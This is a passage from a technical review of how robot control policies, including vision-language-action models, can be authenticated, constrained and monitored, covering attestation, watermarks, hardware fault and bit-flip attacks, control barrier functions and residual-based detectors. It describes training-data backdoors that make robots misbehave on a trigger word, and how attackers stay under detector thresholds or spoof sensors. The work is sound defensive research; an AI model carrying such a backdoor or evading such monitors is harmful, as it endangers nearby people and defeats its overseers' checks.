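A study of smart locks shows why the comparison should be in ordinary code. In *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) put language models in control of a simulated front door and sent them requests to unlock it when the home's current state didn't authorise it. With no rule, the models complied in 87% of cases. With the full policy in words and a tool for reading the home's state, they still complied in 25%. A separate language model acting as a checker let through 18%. The researchers' rule-checking program blocked all 682 violations, allowed all 150 legitimate requests, and took about 1 ms per decision. That's fast enough for unlocking a door, but it would use up the entire cycle of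 a 1,000 Hz controller.

Signed missions also describe actions much more coarsely than motor commands do. A mission can permit "pick up the cup" but doesn't contain the joint angles for doing so. If a plan step passes both gates and a VLA then converts it into motion, the signature provides no evidence that the motion is right.

### Attesting the software

Remote attestation provides evidence about the program that produced a command. When a protected area of a processor loads a program, the hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of the code and its initial data, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. A remote verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value. A system can tie this evidence to individual commands by releasing the command-signing key only to software with the expected measurement. A valid command signature then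 also implies that the expected software was loaded.

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, use attestation to let regulators check what an AI agent did. They run the agent's control program in a protected area of an Intel processor and its language model on a protected Nvidia H100 graphics chip, with an overhead below 1%. Their agents use software tools and don't control robots, and few robots could carry an H100, which is a data-centre chip. The researchers also exclude attacks by people with physical access to the machine, which is a larger gap for a robot in a warehouse than for a server in a locked building.

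For a robot policy, the measurement would have to cover the conversion statistics as well as the weights, in line with Tai's recommendation. Even a complete measurement describes only the software as it was loaded, so it doesn't reveal later changes in memory.

### Watermarks identify a model, not a command

A watermark can show which model a robot's behaviour derives from. Many policies, including SmolVLA and the π series, start each action chunk from random numbers, or noise, and refine them step by step into actions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, replace some of this noise z with

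z′ = √(1 − β²) z + β r

where r is a second set of random numbers, generated from a secret key, and β sets the strength of the mark. Both z and r have a variance of 1, so z′ does too: (1 − β²) + β² = 1. Without the key, the marked noise looks the same as ordinary noise. To test a suspect robot, the model's owner records its actions, works backwards to the noise that probably produced them, and checks whether it correlates with r. Using 16 test runs of the robot, the method recognised the marked policy every time in all four combinations of model and simulated benchmark, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

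*Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) presents a way to detect a policy's watermark from video of the robot alone. The method concentrates the policy's random variation in a secret frequency band. An investigator could use it after an accident to find out which policy was running, even if the robot's logs were missing. Amir and colleagues distinguish this from watermarks that protect a control system in real time, which add a known signal to the motor commands to expose false sensor readings.

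Neither watermarking method can authenticate a single command, because the evidence is statistical and builds up over many actions. The noise-based method also marks only some of the chunks. A 1% false-positive rate is acceptable in a dispute over ownership, but a controller that accepted 1% of forged commands would accept ten a second if it received 1,000 forgeries a second. Watermarks are also meant to survive alteration, whereas a MAC should fail if a single bit changes. The noise-based mark usually remained detectable after clipping, smoothing, random jitter or delay, so an attacker could probably shift a few commands by 2 mm without removing it. Replaying a recording of a marked motion also preserves the mark.

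### Faults in the computation

Signing happens after the policy has computed its action, so a fault in that computation produces a wrong command with a valid signature. *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021) describes how to study such faults by altering stored values, such as weights, before a run or by disturbing intermediate results during it.

In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used electromagnetic pulses to cause faults in a small computer running SmolVLA, which controlled a cheap six-jointed arm. After each pulse, they recomputed the action chunk from the same images, joint positions and noise, and compared the two versions. The table gives the results for two stages of the computation, as percentages of pulses. The remaining pulses, about two thirds, didn't change the chunk.

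| Effect on the chunk | While processing an image | While the language model read its input | Simple check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an invalid number | 17.5 | 16.3 | Test for invalid numbers |
| Changes by at least 10°, with joint limits broken or a jump of over 10° per step | 0.0 | 0.3 | Joint and step limits |
| Changes by at least 10°, but looks like ordinary motion | 7.2 | 3.8 | None of these |
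| Changes by less than 10° | 11.4 | 13.5 | None of these |

The rare erratic chunks were the most dangerous. Some differed from the correct plan by more than 100°, and the arm carried them out in under a second. In one recorded episode, the arm lunged towards a hand reaching into the box. The next correct chunks brought it back within about two seconds.

Faults in the weights last longer. When Horvath and colleagues disturbed the computer while it was loading part of the policy, 17% of 163 loads left corrupted weights in memory, which stayed corrupted until the next load. About a third of the corrupted loads produced erratic plans, and most of the rest produced invalid numbers. The file on disk was unchanged, so a hash of the file would have matched. Encrypting the memory didn't help because damaged blocks decrypted to random values. Horvath and colleagues recommend hashing the weights in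 memory at regular intervals, which would detect lasting damage but not a fault that affects only a single calculation.

The effect of a small amount of damage depends on where it occurs. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, flipped bits in weights stored as 8-bit integers. In one group of simulated tasks, OpenVLA succeeded 88% of the time when intact and 80% after 300 random flips, but failed all 50 attempts after three deliberately chosen ones. Each action was slightly wrong, and the errors built up over about 200 steps. The π-series policies, which refine noise into actions, failed only after roughly 100 to 300 chosen flips. On a real arm, a π-series policy succeeded in 14 of 20 trials when intact, 16 of 20 after 100 random flips and none of 20 after 100 chosen ones. Gao and colleagues flipped the bits in software, with full knowledge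 of the weights, so they haven't shown that an attacker could cause the same flips through hardware.

The damage also depends on the number format. A bit flip in an 8-bit integer can change a weight only within a fixed range, whereas in a floating-point format it can turn a tiny weight into an enormous one. In one floating-point weight block that Horvath and colleagues damaged, values with magnitudes below 0.05 became as large as 24,768.

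Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that can repair small errors. Gao and colleagues estimate that even one check byte for every eight bytes of weights would add about 0.9 GB to a 7-billion-parameter model. Protecting only the most sensitive 3.1% of OpenVLA's weights kept its success rate at 60% after an attacker flipped 100 chosen bits, even when the attacker could search the remaining weights for new targets. The same approach failed for π0, where protecting 14% of the part that generates actions only moved the damage elsewhere.

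Memory protection doesn't cover errors in arithmetic. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CREATE*, simulated such errors in an agent that plays Minecraft. A language model planned the agent's tasks, and a smaller network chose each action. Both tolerated about one wrong bit in 10 million, and the smaller network tolerated far higher error rates than the planner. But these errors were random, and the study by Gao and colleagues suggests that tolerance of random errors is weak evidence of tolerance of deliberate changes.

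### Why recomputing an action is difficult

Computing every action twice and comparing the results can catch these faults. Xie and colleagues note that duplicate computation adds a lot of overhead, and that recomputing after an error can take too long for a robot that has to react in real time.

Policies that start from random noise are also harder to check, because two correct runs can produce different actions. One may reach for a cup from the left and the other from the right. The checking computer therefore needs the same noise as the run it is checking. But if the policy's computer picks the noise and reports it, an attacker who controls that computer can try many values and keep the one that produces the action they want. The checker would reproduce this action exactly and approve it. It's safer for the checker to choose the noise, or for both computers to derive it from a shared key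 and a counter.

Two computers may produce different results from identical inputs. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, while 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) equals 0, because the 1 is lost when the computer rounds the sum in brackets. Graphics chips split long sums among many processing units, and different chips or software versions may add the parts in a different order.

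In the SmolVLA experiment, the recomputed chunk usually matched exactly because the same computer ran both calculations. This method works for brief faults, but if the weights in the computer's memory are damaged, both calculations produce the same wrong answer. A separate computer avoids this problem but reintroduces rounding differences, so the comparison needs a tolerance, and tampering within that tolerance goes undetected. No tolerance works for the gripper, because in the SmolVLA fault that Nguyen and colleagues found, a difference in numerical precision was enough to turn "open" into "closed". A tolerance wide enough to allow for that would accept any gripper command.

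Using the same hardware, software version and order of operations on two computers can make their outputs match bit for bit, with some loss of speed and flexibility. Comparing the outputs can then reveal a fault in either computer, but not an error in the weights given to both.

### Valid signatures on a poisoned policy

Someone who contributes training data can change a policy before anyone signs or measures it. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained SmolVLA to place a Lego brick on a square. They used 320 ordinary demonstrations and up to three poisoned ones, which linked a trigger word to an unrelated movement. With three poisoned demonstrations, the real arm never completed the task when the trigger word appeared in the instruction. Without the word, it succeeded about half the time, the same as a policy trained on clean data, so ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed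 the problem.

A single poisoned demonstration reduced the policy's success rate to 6.7% when the trigger word was present. The unfamiliar word itself caused part of that drop, since the clean policy succeeded only 27.8% of the time with it. The arm's movements still looked plausible, so a check on the shape of the motion would probably have missed the change. Bühler and Schutera tested one task, one policy and one type of arm, and it's unclear whether so few demonstrations would have the same effect in a much larger dataset.

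Researchers at Binghamton University showed a similar weakness in a language model that plans a robot's tasks. *MuTRAP* (2025) describes their attack, in which the hidden behaviour enters when someone adapts a general model to a particular robot's work. Popular Science reports that when the team asked a robot to cut an apple and included the trigger in the request, the robot cut a plastic model of a human hand instead. The team presented the work at the robotics conference IROS in 2026, along with PROTEA, a defence in which another language model reviews each step of the plan. Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, called the defence "reasonably accurate".

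In both cases, the robot's commands would carry valid signatures. Attestation would also succeed if the owner calculated the expected measurement from the poisoned weights. A second computer with the same weights would produce the same actions. A gate that checks the plan against a signed mission could still stop the Binghamton robot, because one step of the plan names the hand, and the gate can compare that name with the objects the user approved. SmolVLA outputs only joint positions, so a gate would have no object name to check.

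## Mathematical guarantees from constraint layers

Software can calculate where a set of joint positions would put the arm, even without object names. A constraint layer can use this to enforce limits on the robot's motion. The stronger methods are proven to keep the robot within its limits whatever the policy outputs. The proofs rely on assumptions about the robot, its sensors and its timing that a real robot satisfies only approximately.

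### Limits on single commands

The simplest method is clipping, which moves any number outside its bounds to the nearest bound. For bounds of −1 and +1,

clip(u) = max(−1, min(1, u))

so 4.0 becomes 1 and 0.9 stays as it is. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on safety layers, also describe smooth alternatives such as tanh(u). Smooth clipping changes legal commands too. It turns 0.90 into about 0.72, which under the robosuite scaling shortens a movement from 4.5 cm to 3.6 cm.

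Clipping each number separately can also change the direction of a movement. If a policy outputs 2.0 forward and 0.5 to the left, clipping to a limit of 1.0 gives 1.0 and 0.5, and the hand moves 27° to the left of forward instead of 14°. Halving both numbers would have kept the direction.

A rate limit restricts the change from one command to the next:

|uₜ − uₜ₋₁| ≤ r

A rate limit slows the robot's response to a wrong command, which leaves time for a person or a monitoring system to notice it. If a position target can move only 1 cm per action, at 20 actions a second, the arm needs 1.5 seconds to reach a forged target 30 cm away. However, a rate limit can also delay a stop. If the commands set speed and can change it by only 0.5 m/s each second, a hand moving at 0.25 m/s travels about 6 cm more before it stops.

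Projection generalises clipping to an allowed set U of any shape. It replaces the command with the nearest member of the set:

Π(u) = the v in U that minimises ‖v − u‖²

Clipping is projection onto a box. If the limit is 0.25 m/s on each axis, the box still allows a diagonal speed of 0.35 m/s. Projection onto a disc of radius 0.25 m/s would reduce that diagonal command to about 0.18 m/s on each axis.

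With fixed limits, none of these methods accounts for the robot's surroundings. A speed that is harmless in open space can break a glass 3 cm away. Forbidding the hand from entering certain places isn't enough either, because a moving arm can't stop instantly. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the robot can keep obeying the rules forever. In their example, a car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit the wall yet, but it is outside the safe set because it can't avoid hitting it.

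If a robot is a distance d from an obstacle and can slow down at a rate a, its highest safe speed is

v = √(2ad)

At 7 cm, with braking of 1 m/s², this gives 0.37 m/s.

### Switching to a trusted backup

The Simplex architecture pairs the policy with a simpler backup controller, such as one that brakes to a standstill. At every step, a monitor does the following:

1. Predict the state that the policy's command would lead to.
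2. If that state is in the safe set, let the command through.
3. Otherwise, run the backup controller instead.

The proof requires a safe set that the robot never leaves while the backup is in control. From any state in the set, an approved command also keeps the robot inside, so a robot that starts in the set stays there forever.

A safe set is hard to calculate in advance for a machine with many joints. The monitor can instead simulate the backup controller from the predicted state and check that the simulated path breaks no rule and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at rest. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that with such checks, even the backup can be an unverified program. If the backup fails to find a new safe path, the robot follows the last path that passed the check.

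The US Air Force has used this kind of system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on its F-16 fighters since 2014. In May 2016, according to Hobbs and colleagues, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and it needed no information about why the pilot had stopped flying properly.

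The system's developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions in their requirements. One pilot had told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Operators might likewise switch off a constraint layer that often spoils a robot's work.

Researchers still favour Simplex for learned controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) bases its runtime safety proposal on it, partly because complete verification of realistic learned systems remains infeasible. One drawback is that the switch is abrupt, and near the boundary control can flip back and forth between the policy and the backup. Another is that stopping isn't always safe. A fixed-wing aircraft has to circle instead, and a humanoid that freezes mid-step may fall over.

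### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state x that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary:

C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}

For a hand near an obstacle, h can be the distance from the hand to the edge of a keep-out zone. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require the rate of change of h, written ḣ, to satisfy

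ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with a constant gain γ:

ḣ ≥ −γh

The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as the robot approaches the boundary, and can't shrink at all on the boundary. To see why this keeps the robot safe, multiply h by e^(γt) and differentiate:

d/dt [h e^(γt)] = (ḣ + γh) e^(γt) ≥ 0

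The product h e^(γt) therefore never falls below its starting value, so

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−γt)

If h is positive at the start, it stays positive.

The next step is to turn this into a condition on the command u. Suppose the state changes according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where f describes how the robot moves without a command and g describes the effect of the command. By the chain rule,

ḣ = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u

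In any given state, everything on the right except u is a known number, so the condition becomes a linear inequality in u. The layer then looks for the command nearest to the policy's own:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖²
subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −γh(x)
and u within the actuator limits

This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. Solving it projects the policy's command onto a set that changes with the robot's state. Each additional hazard adds an inequality. If the command already satisfies all the inequalities, it goes through unchanged. Strictly, h is a control barrier function only if every state in the safe set has at least one permitted command that satisfies the condition.

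*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) reports that filters working directly from a precomputed safe set typically act only at its boundary. Its method converts such sets into barrier functions with an adjustable gain, which determines how early the constraint layer intervenes.

### A speed cap worked through

Suppose a robot hand is moving straight towards the keep-out zone around a glass, and u is its speed in that direction. Then ḣ = −u, and the barrier condition becomes

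u ≤ γh

With a margin of h = 0.07 m and a gain of 2 per second, the layer caps speed towards the glass at 0.14 m/s. It does not change sideways motion, so a command of 0.25 m/s towards the glass and 0.10 m/s to the left becomes 0.14 and 0.10 m/s. Halving the margin halves the cap. Doubling the gain would raise the cap to 0.28 m/s, and the original command would pass unchanged.

Now suppose the camera software places the glass 5 cm further away than it is. The layer still calculates a margin of 7 cm, but the true margin is 2 cm and the true cap is 0.04 m/s. The layer allows 0.14 m/s, which is 3.5 times too fast. If the policy keeps commanding 0.25 m/s, the hand moves as follows:

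| Time (s) | Margin the layer calculates (cm) | True margin (cm) | Speed allowed (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 14.0 |
| 0.17 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.50 | 2.6 | −2.4 | 5.2 |
| 1.00 | 0.9 | −4.1 | 1.9 |

The hand enters the keep-out zone after 0.17 seconds and ends up almost 5 cm inside it. The layer solves its program correctly at every step, and a log of its calculated margins would contain only positive numbers.

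### Why the guarantee ignores the sender

The derivation above does not depend on the command's source. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point about safety layers in general, noting that the guarantee holds whichever controller issues the commands. The layer reduces a 0.25 m/s command to 0.14 m/s whether the command is genuine, forged, or produced by a policy with poisoned training data or damaged weights. It therefore bounds harm without verifying authenticity, and would still do so if an attacker had stolen every signing key.

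For the same reason, a constraint layer can't replace authentication. An intervention is weak evidence of an attack, because a policy that tends to move too fast near obstacles will also trigger the layer. A long period without interventions doesn't show that the commands were genuine either.

Like any check, the layer offers no protection against an attacker who replaces commands after it. Smaller changes at that point do less damage, because the layer measures the margin again at each step and corrects some of the error. Suppose an altered setting in the motor drive triples every speed. In the simple example, this has the same effect as a gain of 6 instead of 2, so the margin shrinks faster but stays positive. A constant error w towards the obstacle is worse. The margin then follows

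ḣ = −γh − w

and settles at −w/γ. An extra 0.05 m/s would leave the hand 2.5 cm inside the keep-out zone, even with the layer ordering it to retreat.

An attacker who can falsify the position of the robot or the obstacle doesn't need to alter the commands. A false position can even make the layer turn a safe command into a dangerous one. The F-16 system has separate integrity tests partly for this reason. They are meant to stop the aircraft from rolling upside down and "pulling up" into the ground if the navigation unit fails. The position estimate, the obstacle map and the layer's own code therefore need at least as much protection as the commands.

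### Errors in the model of the robot

Every guarantee of this kind applies to a mathematical model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from that model. If a heavy load makes the hand drift towards the obstacle at up to 0.03 m/s, then by the formula −w/γ the hand can end up 1.5 cm inside the zone. Designers who know the maximum drift can subtract it from the speed cap, which falls from 0.14 to 0.11 m/s, but the arm then moves more slowly even when it carries nothing.

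The guarantees also depend on a model of the geometry. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that their AEGIS layer keeps the robot's hand from hitting an obstacle. The theorem doesn't cover the forearm, and it assumes that the software identifies the right obstacle and that the two ellipsoids it uses completely enclose the obstacle and the hand.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends the protection to the wrist and forearm but not to the elbow or upper arm. The policy commands only the hand's motion, so the layer has to predict how the other parts will move. An arm with spare joints can produce the same hand motion in several ways, and the simulated arm's controller may not use the one the layer predicts. Agarwal therefore treats the system's results as experimental evidence and doesn't claim that the guarantee applies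 to it.

### Errors and attacks in sensing

If a designer knows that the distance estimate could be off by up to 5 cm, they can have the layer subtract 5 cm from every margin. In the example, this gives the correct cap of 0.04 m/s. But the arm would slow down just as much when the estimate was right, and it could never work within 5 cm of the zone.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) reports a test of the effect on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The robot estimated its position from its own movements and underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. The researchers also shifted its estimate 15 cm to one side. The robot avoided two obstacles in 7 of 10 runs with an ordinary barrier function and in 10 of 10 with one that allowed for the error. The sample is small, but motion-capture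 recordings support the explanation, showing that the robot's estimated path cleared the obstacles while its real path entered the keep-out zones.

In a simulation with a quadrotor drone, the ordinary barrier function allowed 0.1% of flights to become unsafe when the errors were small and 17.7% when they were three times as large. There are several ways to allow for larger errors, each with a cost:

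- The layer can look for one command that is safe for every position the robot might be in. In the drone simulation, this method had no unsafe flights, but 2–3% of flights ran out of time. If the robot could be on either side of an obstacle's centre, a turn that is right for one position is wrong for the other.
- The layer can tighten the condition at the estimated position. The adaptive version of this method that Rober and colleagues tested was as safe as the first at small errors, but 15.7% of flights became unsafe at the larger ones.
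- A neural network can learn how much to tighten the condition. This had no unsafe flights and no timeouts in the drone simulation, and it is the version that ran on the Go2. However, it has no formal guarantee.

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) addresses attacks on sensors by assuming a limit on how many readings the attacker controls. A limit on the size of the error would be of little use, because an attacker can report any position. The drone in the paper has eight readings, two each for its position and speed along two axes, and at most one is false. The software leaves out each reading in turn and uses recent commands and a model of the drone to check whether the others are consistent. Each consistent combination gives a possible state, and the constraint layer looks for a command that is safe in all of them.

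The researchers flew a real drone inside a 6-metre square. With an ordinary safety filter, it left the square when they froze one position reading, scaled it down or shifted it by 1.5 metres, but not when they added random noise. The new filter brought the drone back inside in each case. The test was favourable because the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first, apart from the altered one, whereas independent sensors would also disagree because of their own errors. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) covers cases in which an attacker controls so many sensors that the remaining ones no longer determine the true state. A layer can still sometimes keep the robot safe by choosing a command that is safe in every possible state, but there are fewer such commands when there are more possible states.

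### Time between updates

The proof assumes that the layer checks the command continuously, but a computer checks it at intervals, and the robot keeps following the same command in between. In the UR10e test described earlier, the arm ran a chunk of 25 actions over 1.25 seconds. If the layer set the speed to 0.14 m/s at the start of the chunk and didn't check again, the hand would reach the boundary after 0.5 seconds and finish 10.5 cm beyond it. Agarwal's layer avoids this by checking before each action, using a fresh measurement of the arm each time.

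Frequent checks don't fully restore the proof. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, show how much stricter the condition has to be for a given time step T. Their first method reduces the speed cap by an amount proportional to T. For the hand in the example, with a top speed of 0.25 m/s and 20 checks a second, the reduction is

γ × T × top speed = 2 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.025 m/s

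so the cap falls from 0.14 to 0.115 m/s. At 1,000 checks a second, the reduction would be only 0.0005 m/s. A more precise method never needs more than half as large a reduction, and needs none here because the hand's speed is constant between checks. Another option is to accept small violations. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that if the error from holding each command is small enough, the robot stays within a slightly larger set.

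The calculation can be too slow for fast control loops. Agarwal's program for five parts of the arm finished within 2.2 ms in 99% of cases on a laptop processor. That is well within the 50 ms between actions for a policy running at 20 actions per second, but longer than the 1 ms cycle of a 1,000 Hz control loop. Simpler programs are faster. Rober and colleagues measured 0.26 ms for an ordinary barrier function in two dimensions.

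### Limits on braking

As the hand approaches the glass, the layer lowers the speed cap, and the arm must brake fast enough to stay under it. In the example, the required braking is γ²h, or 0.28 m/s² at the start. A heavily loaded robot that can brake at only 0.1 m/s² would need 9.8 cm to stop from 0.14 m/s, but it has only 7 cm. The layer would therefore allow a speed from which the robot can no longer avoid the zone.

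The problem is that the example treats speed as something the command can change instantly. When the command is an acceleration or a motor torque, a margin based on distance alone doesn't work at all. The current command affects the speed only later, so u disappears from the formula for ḣ, and the inequality places no limit on it. One solution for a straight approach is to subtract the stopping distance from the margin:

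h = d − v²/(2a)

This h depends on the speed, so the acceleration appears in ḣ again. Finding a function that works within the actuators' limits is difficult for more complicated machines, and Ames and colleagues called this an open question in 2016.

### When no command satisfies every condition

Several hazards can require contradictory commands. Suppose a person's hand moves towards the robot at 0.30 m/s, and the margin is 7 cm. The robot must retreat at no less than 0.16 m/s to satisfy the barrier condition. If a wall is 5 cm behind it, the condition for the wall limits the retreat to 0.10 m/s. No speed satisfies both conditions, so the quadratic program has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that identify regions where a solution always exists, but only for robots with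 linear dynamics and conditions of a particular form.

A designer has to decide in advance what the robot does when no command satisfies all the constraints. Agarwal's software logs the event and executes the policy's original action. That may be reasonable in an experiment, but it removes the protection when hazards are hardest to avoid, and an attacker who could cause such a conflict could get any command through. The drone software from Tan and Sundar's team commands zero speed instead. This is a better default against a hostile command, though standing still wouldn't help a robot between a wall and an approaching hand.

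### Slow wrong motions

Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the hazards the designer has expressed as h. In the example, a forged command of 0.10 m/s towards the glass is below the cap and passes unchanged. Commands that move the hand away from the glass have no cap. An intruder could move the hand 30 cm in three seconds, pick up the wrong medicine bottle and put it on the patient's tray without reducing the margin to zero. The rounding fault that turned "open" into "closed" would also pass, because closing the gripper barely changes the hand's distance from an obstacle.

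Adding barrier functions helps with hazards that someone has foreseen and the robot can measure. A barrier function can't simply forbid contact with the bottles, since the robot has to grasp one of them. A designer could shrink the safe set to a narrow tube around the intended path, which would exclude most wrong motions. But the constraint layer would then need a trustworthy copy of that path, because someone who could forge the path could move the tube with it.

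## What physics-based checks can detect in principle

A constraint layer limits where a command can take the robot. A physics-based detector checks afterwards whether the robot's motion matches what the command should have produced, so it can reveal faults and attacks that keep every command within those limits. The smallest deviation it can detect depends on noise and on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. An attacker who controls enough of the system can evade the detector completely.

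### Residuals

The detector needs a model of the robot. In the simplest model, each command u is a movement in millimetres along one axis, and the hand makes exactly that movement:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ

The detector adds the command to the last measured position y to get a prediction ŷ, then subtracts the prediction from the next measurement to get the residual r:

ŷₖ₊₁ = yₖ + uₖ
rₖ₊₁ = yₖ₊₁ − ŷₖ₊₁

Suppose the sensors measure the hand's position as 100 mm and the command is to move it by +10 mm. The predicted position is 110 mm, so a reading of 106 mm gives a residual of −4 mm. The cause could be a slipping belt, an altered setting in the motor drive or a false reading, and the residual alone isn't enough to determine which.

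A model of a real arm has to include inertia, friction and delay. Engineers can derive one from the laws of mechanics or fit one to recordings of normal motion. Many detectors use a Kalman filter, which estimates the robot's state by weighing the model's prediction against each noisy measurement. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) uses a different residual, the gap between the measurement and the planned trajectory.

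### Stateless and cumulative tests

A stateless test looks at one residual at a time and raises an alarm if

|rₖ| > τ

where τ is the threshold. It has no memory, so a deviation just below the threshold can continue forever.

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running total S of the residuals. It starts at zero and follows

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + |rₖ| − δ)

The test raises an alarm if S exceeds τ, then resets S to zero. The allowance δ has to be larger than the average size of a residual in normal operation, so that S keeps falling back to zero when nothing is wrong. With an allowance of 0.2 mm and a threshold of 3 mm, a steady residual of 0.5 mm adds 0.3 mm to S at each step and sets off the alarm at the eleventh step. A stateless test with a threshold of 1 mm would never raise an alarm for this residual.

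CUSUM is a version of the sequential probability ratio test, an older statistical procedure that reaches a decision as quickly as possible for given error probabilities. According to *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017), CUSUM adapts the test so that detection can happen repeatedly.

### How far an undetected attacker can move the hand

Suppose there is no noise and an attacker knows the test and its settings. If the attacker makes the hand move slightly more than commanded, the residual equals the extra movement. If the attacker falsifies the position reading instead, the residual equals the change in the false offset. Either way, the total error after n steps can't exceed the sum of the residuals' magnitudes.

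The stateless test allows a deviation of up to τ at each step, so if τ is 1 mm, an attacker can move the hand 100 mm off course in 100 steps.

For CUSUM, the total S rises by at least |r| − δ at each step. Adding this up over n steps, and using the fact that S can't exceed τ without an alarm, gives

|r₁| + |r₂| + … + |rₙ| ≤ τ + nδ

With a threshold of 3 mm and an allowance of 0.2 mm, the limit after 100 steps is 3 + 100 × 0.2 = 23 mm. The two tests compare as follows:

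| Steps | Undetected error with the stateless test (mm) | Undetected error with CUSUM (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 203 |

CUSUM allows a larger single jump, so it makes sense to run both tests. CUSUM also slows the attacker down but doesn't stop them. After using up the 3 mm, the attacker can still move the hand off course by 0.2 mm per step, or 4 mm per second at 20 actions per second.

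Without noise, a stateless threshold of 0.23 mm would give the same 23 mm limit. With noise, a single noisy residual of 0.8 mm would trigger that test but raise the CUSUM total by only 0.6 mm. Noise also weakens CUSUM, because the allowance has to be larger than the average ordinary residual. If that average is 0.5 mm, the limit after 100 steps rises above 53 mm.

An attacker has to push every residual in the same direction to move the hand as far as possible. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds tests of whether the residuals still look random. To pass these tests too, the attacker has to mix positive and negative residuals, which partly cancel. A heavy load can also push residuals to one side, so the robot's model would have to account for the load.

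### False alarms and the alarm budget

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of its decisions in normal operation that are false alarms. Even a low rate can exceed the alarm budget, which is the number of false alarms an operator will accept in a given time, if the detector makes many decisions. Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, studied a detector for a surgical research robot that scores the robot's data in windows of 227 milliseconds. It makes 15,850 decisions per hour of surgery, so a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about 160 false alarms an hour. If the surgeon's alarm budget is one an hour, the rate must be no higher than about 0.006%.

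Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked window gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it doesn't show how a detector would perform in use.

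Suppose 1% of clean windows score higher than every attacked window, perhaps because the robot is bumping into something, and the other 99% score lower than every attacked window. The AUC is then 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch an attack also flags that 1%, which is about 160 false alarms an hour. On the surgical robot, which deviations counted as detectable depended on whether the detector was judged by AUC or by a limit on false alarms.

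Textbook formulas for setting the threshold are also unreliable, because they usually assume that successive residuals are independent, whereas an error in the estimated state carries over from one step to the next. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (Porter, Joshi and colleagues, 2018) therefore sets thresholds by counting false alarms in attack-free operation.

### Measuring damage instead of detections

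Even at a fixed alarm budget, the detection rate is of little use for judging a detector against an attacker who adapts. Every detector has a detection rate of 0% against an attacker who knows its threshold and stays just below it. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed measuring the damage instead. For each threshold, they find the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause, and plot it against the average time between false alarms. The better detector allows less deviation for the same average time between false alarms. The limits of 100 mm and 23 mm above are a simple case of this largest deviation, with no noise and so no false alarms.

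The researchers applied the measure in three settings, starting with a room-sized water treatment plant built for experiments. One of its tanks stops filling when the sensor reports 0.8 m and overflows at 1.1 m, so an attacker can cause a flood by making the reported level rise more slowly than the real one. With a stateless test, undetected attacks could spill water unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented a spill with about one false alarm every 170 minutes. This rate is approximate because eight hours of attack-free operation would contain only about three such alarms.

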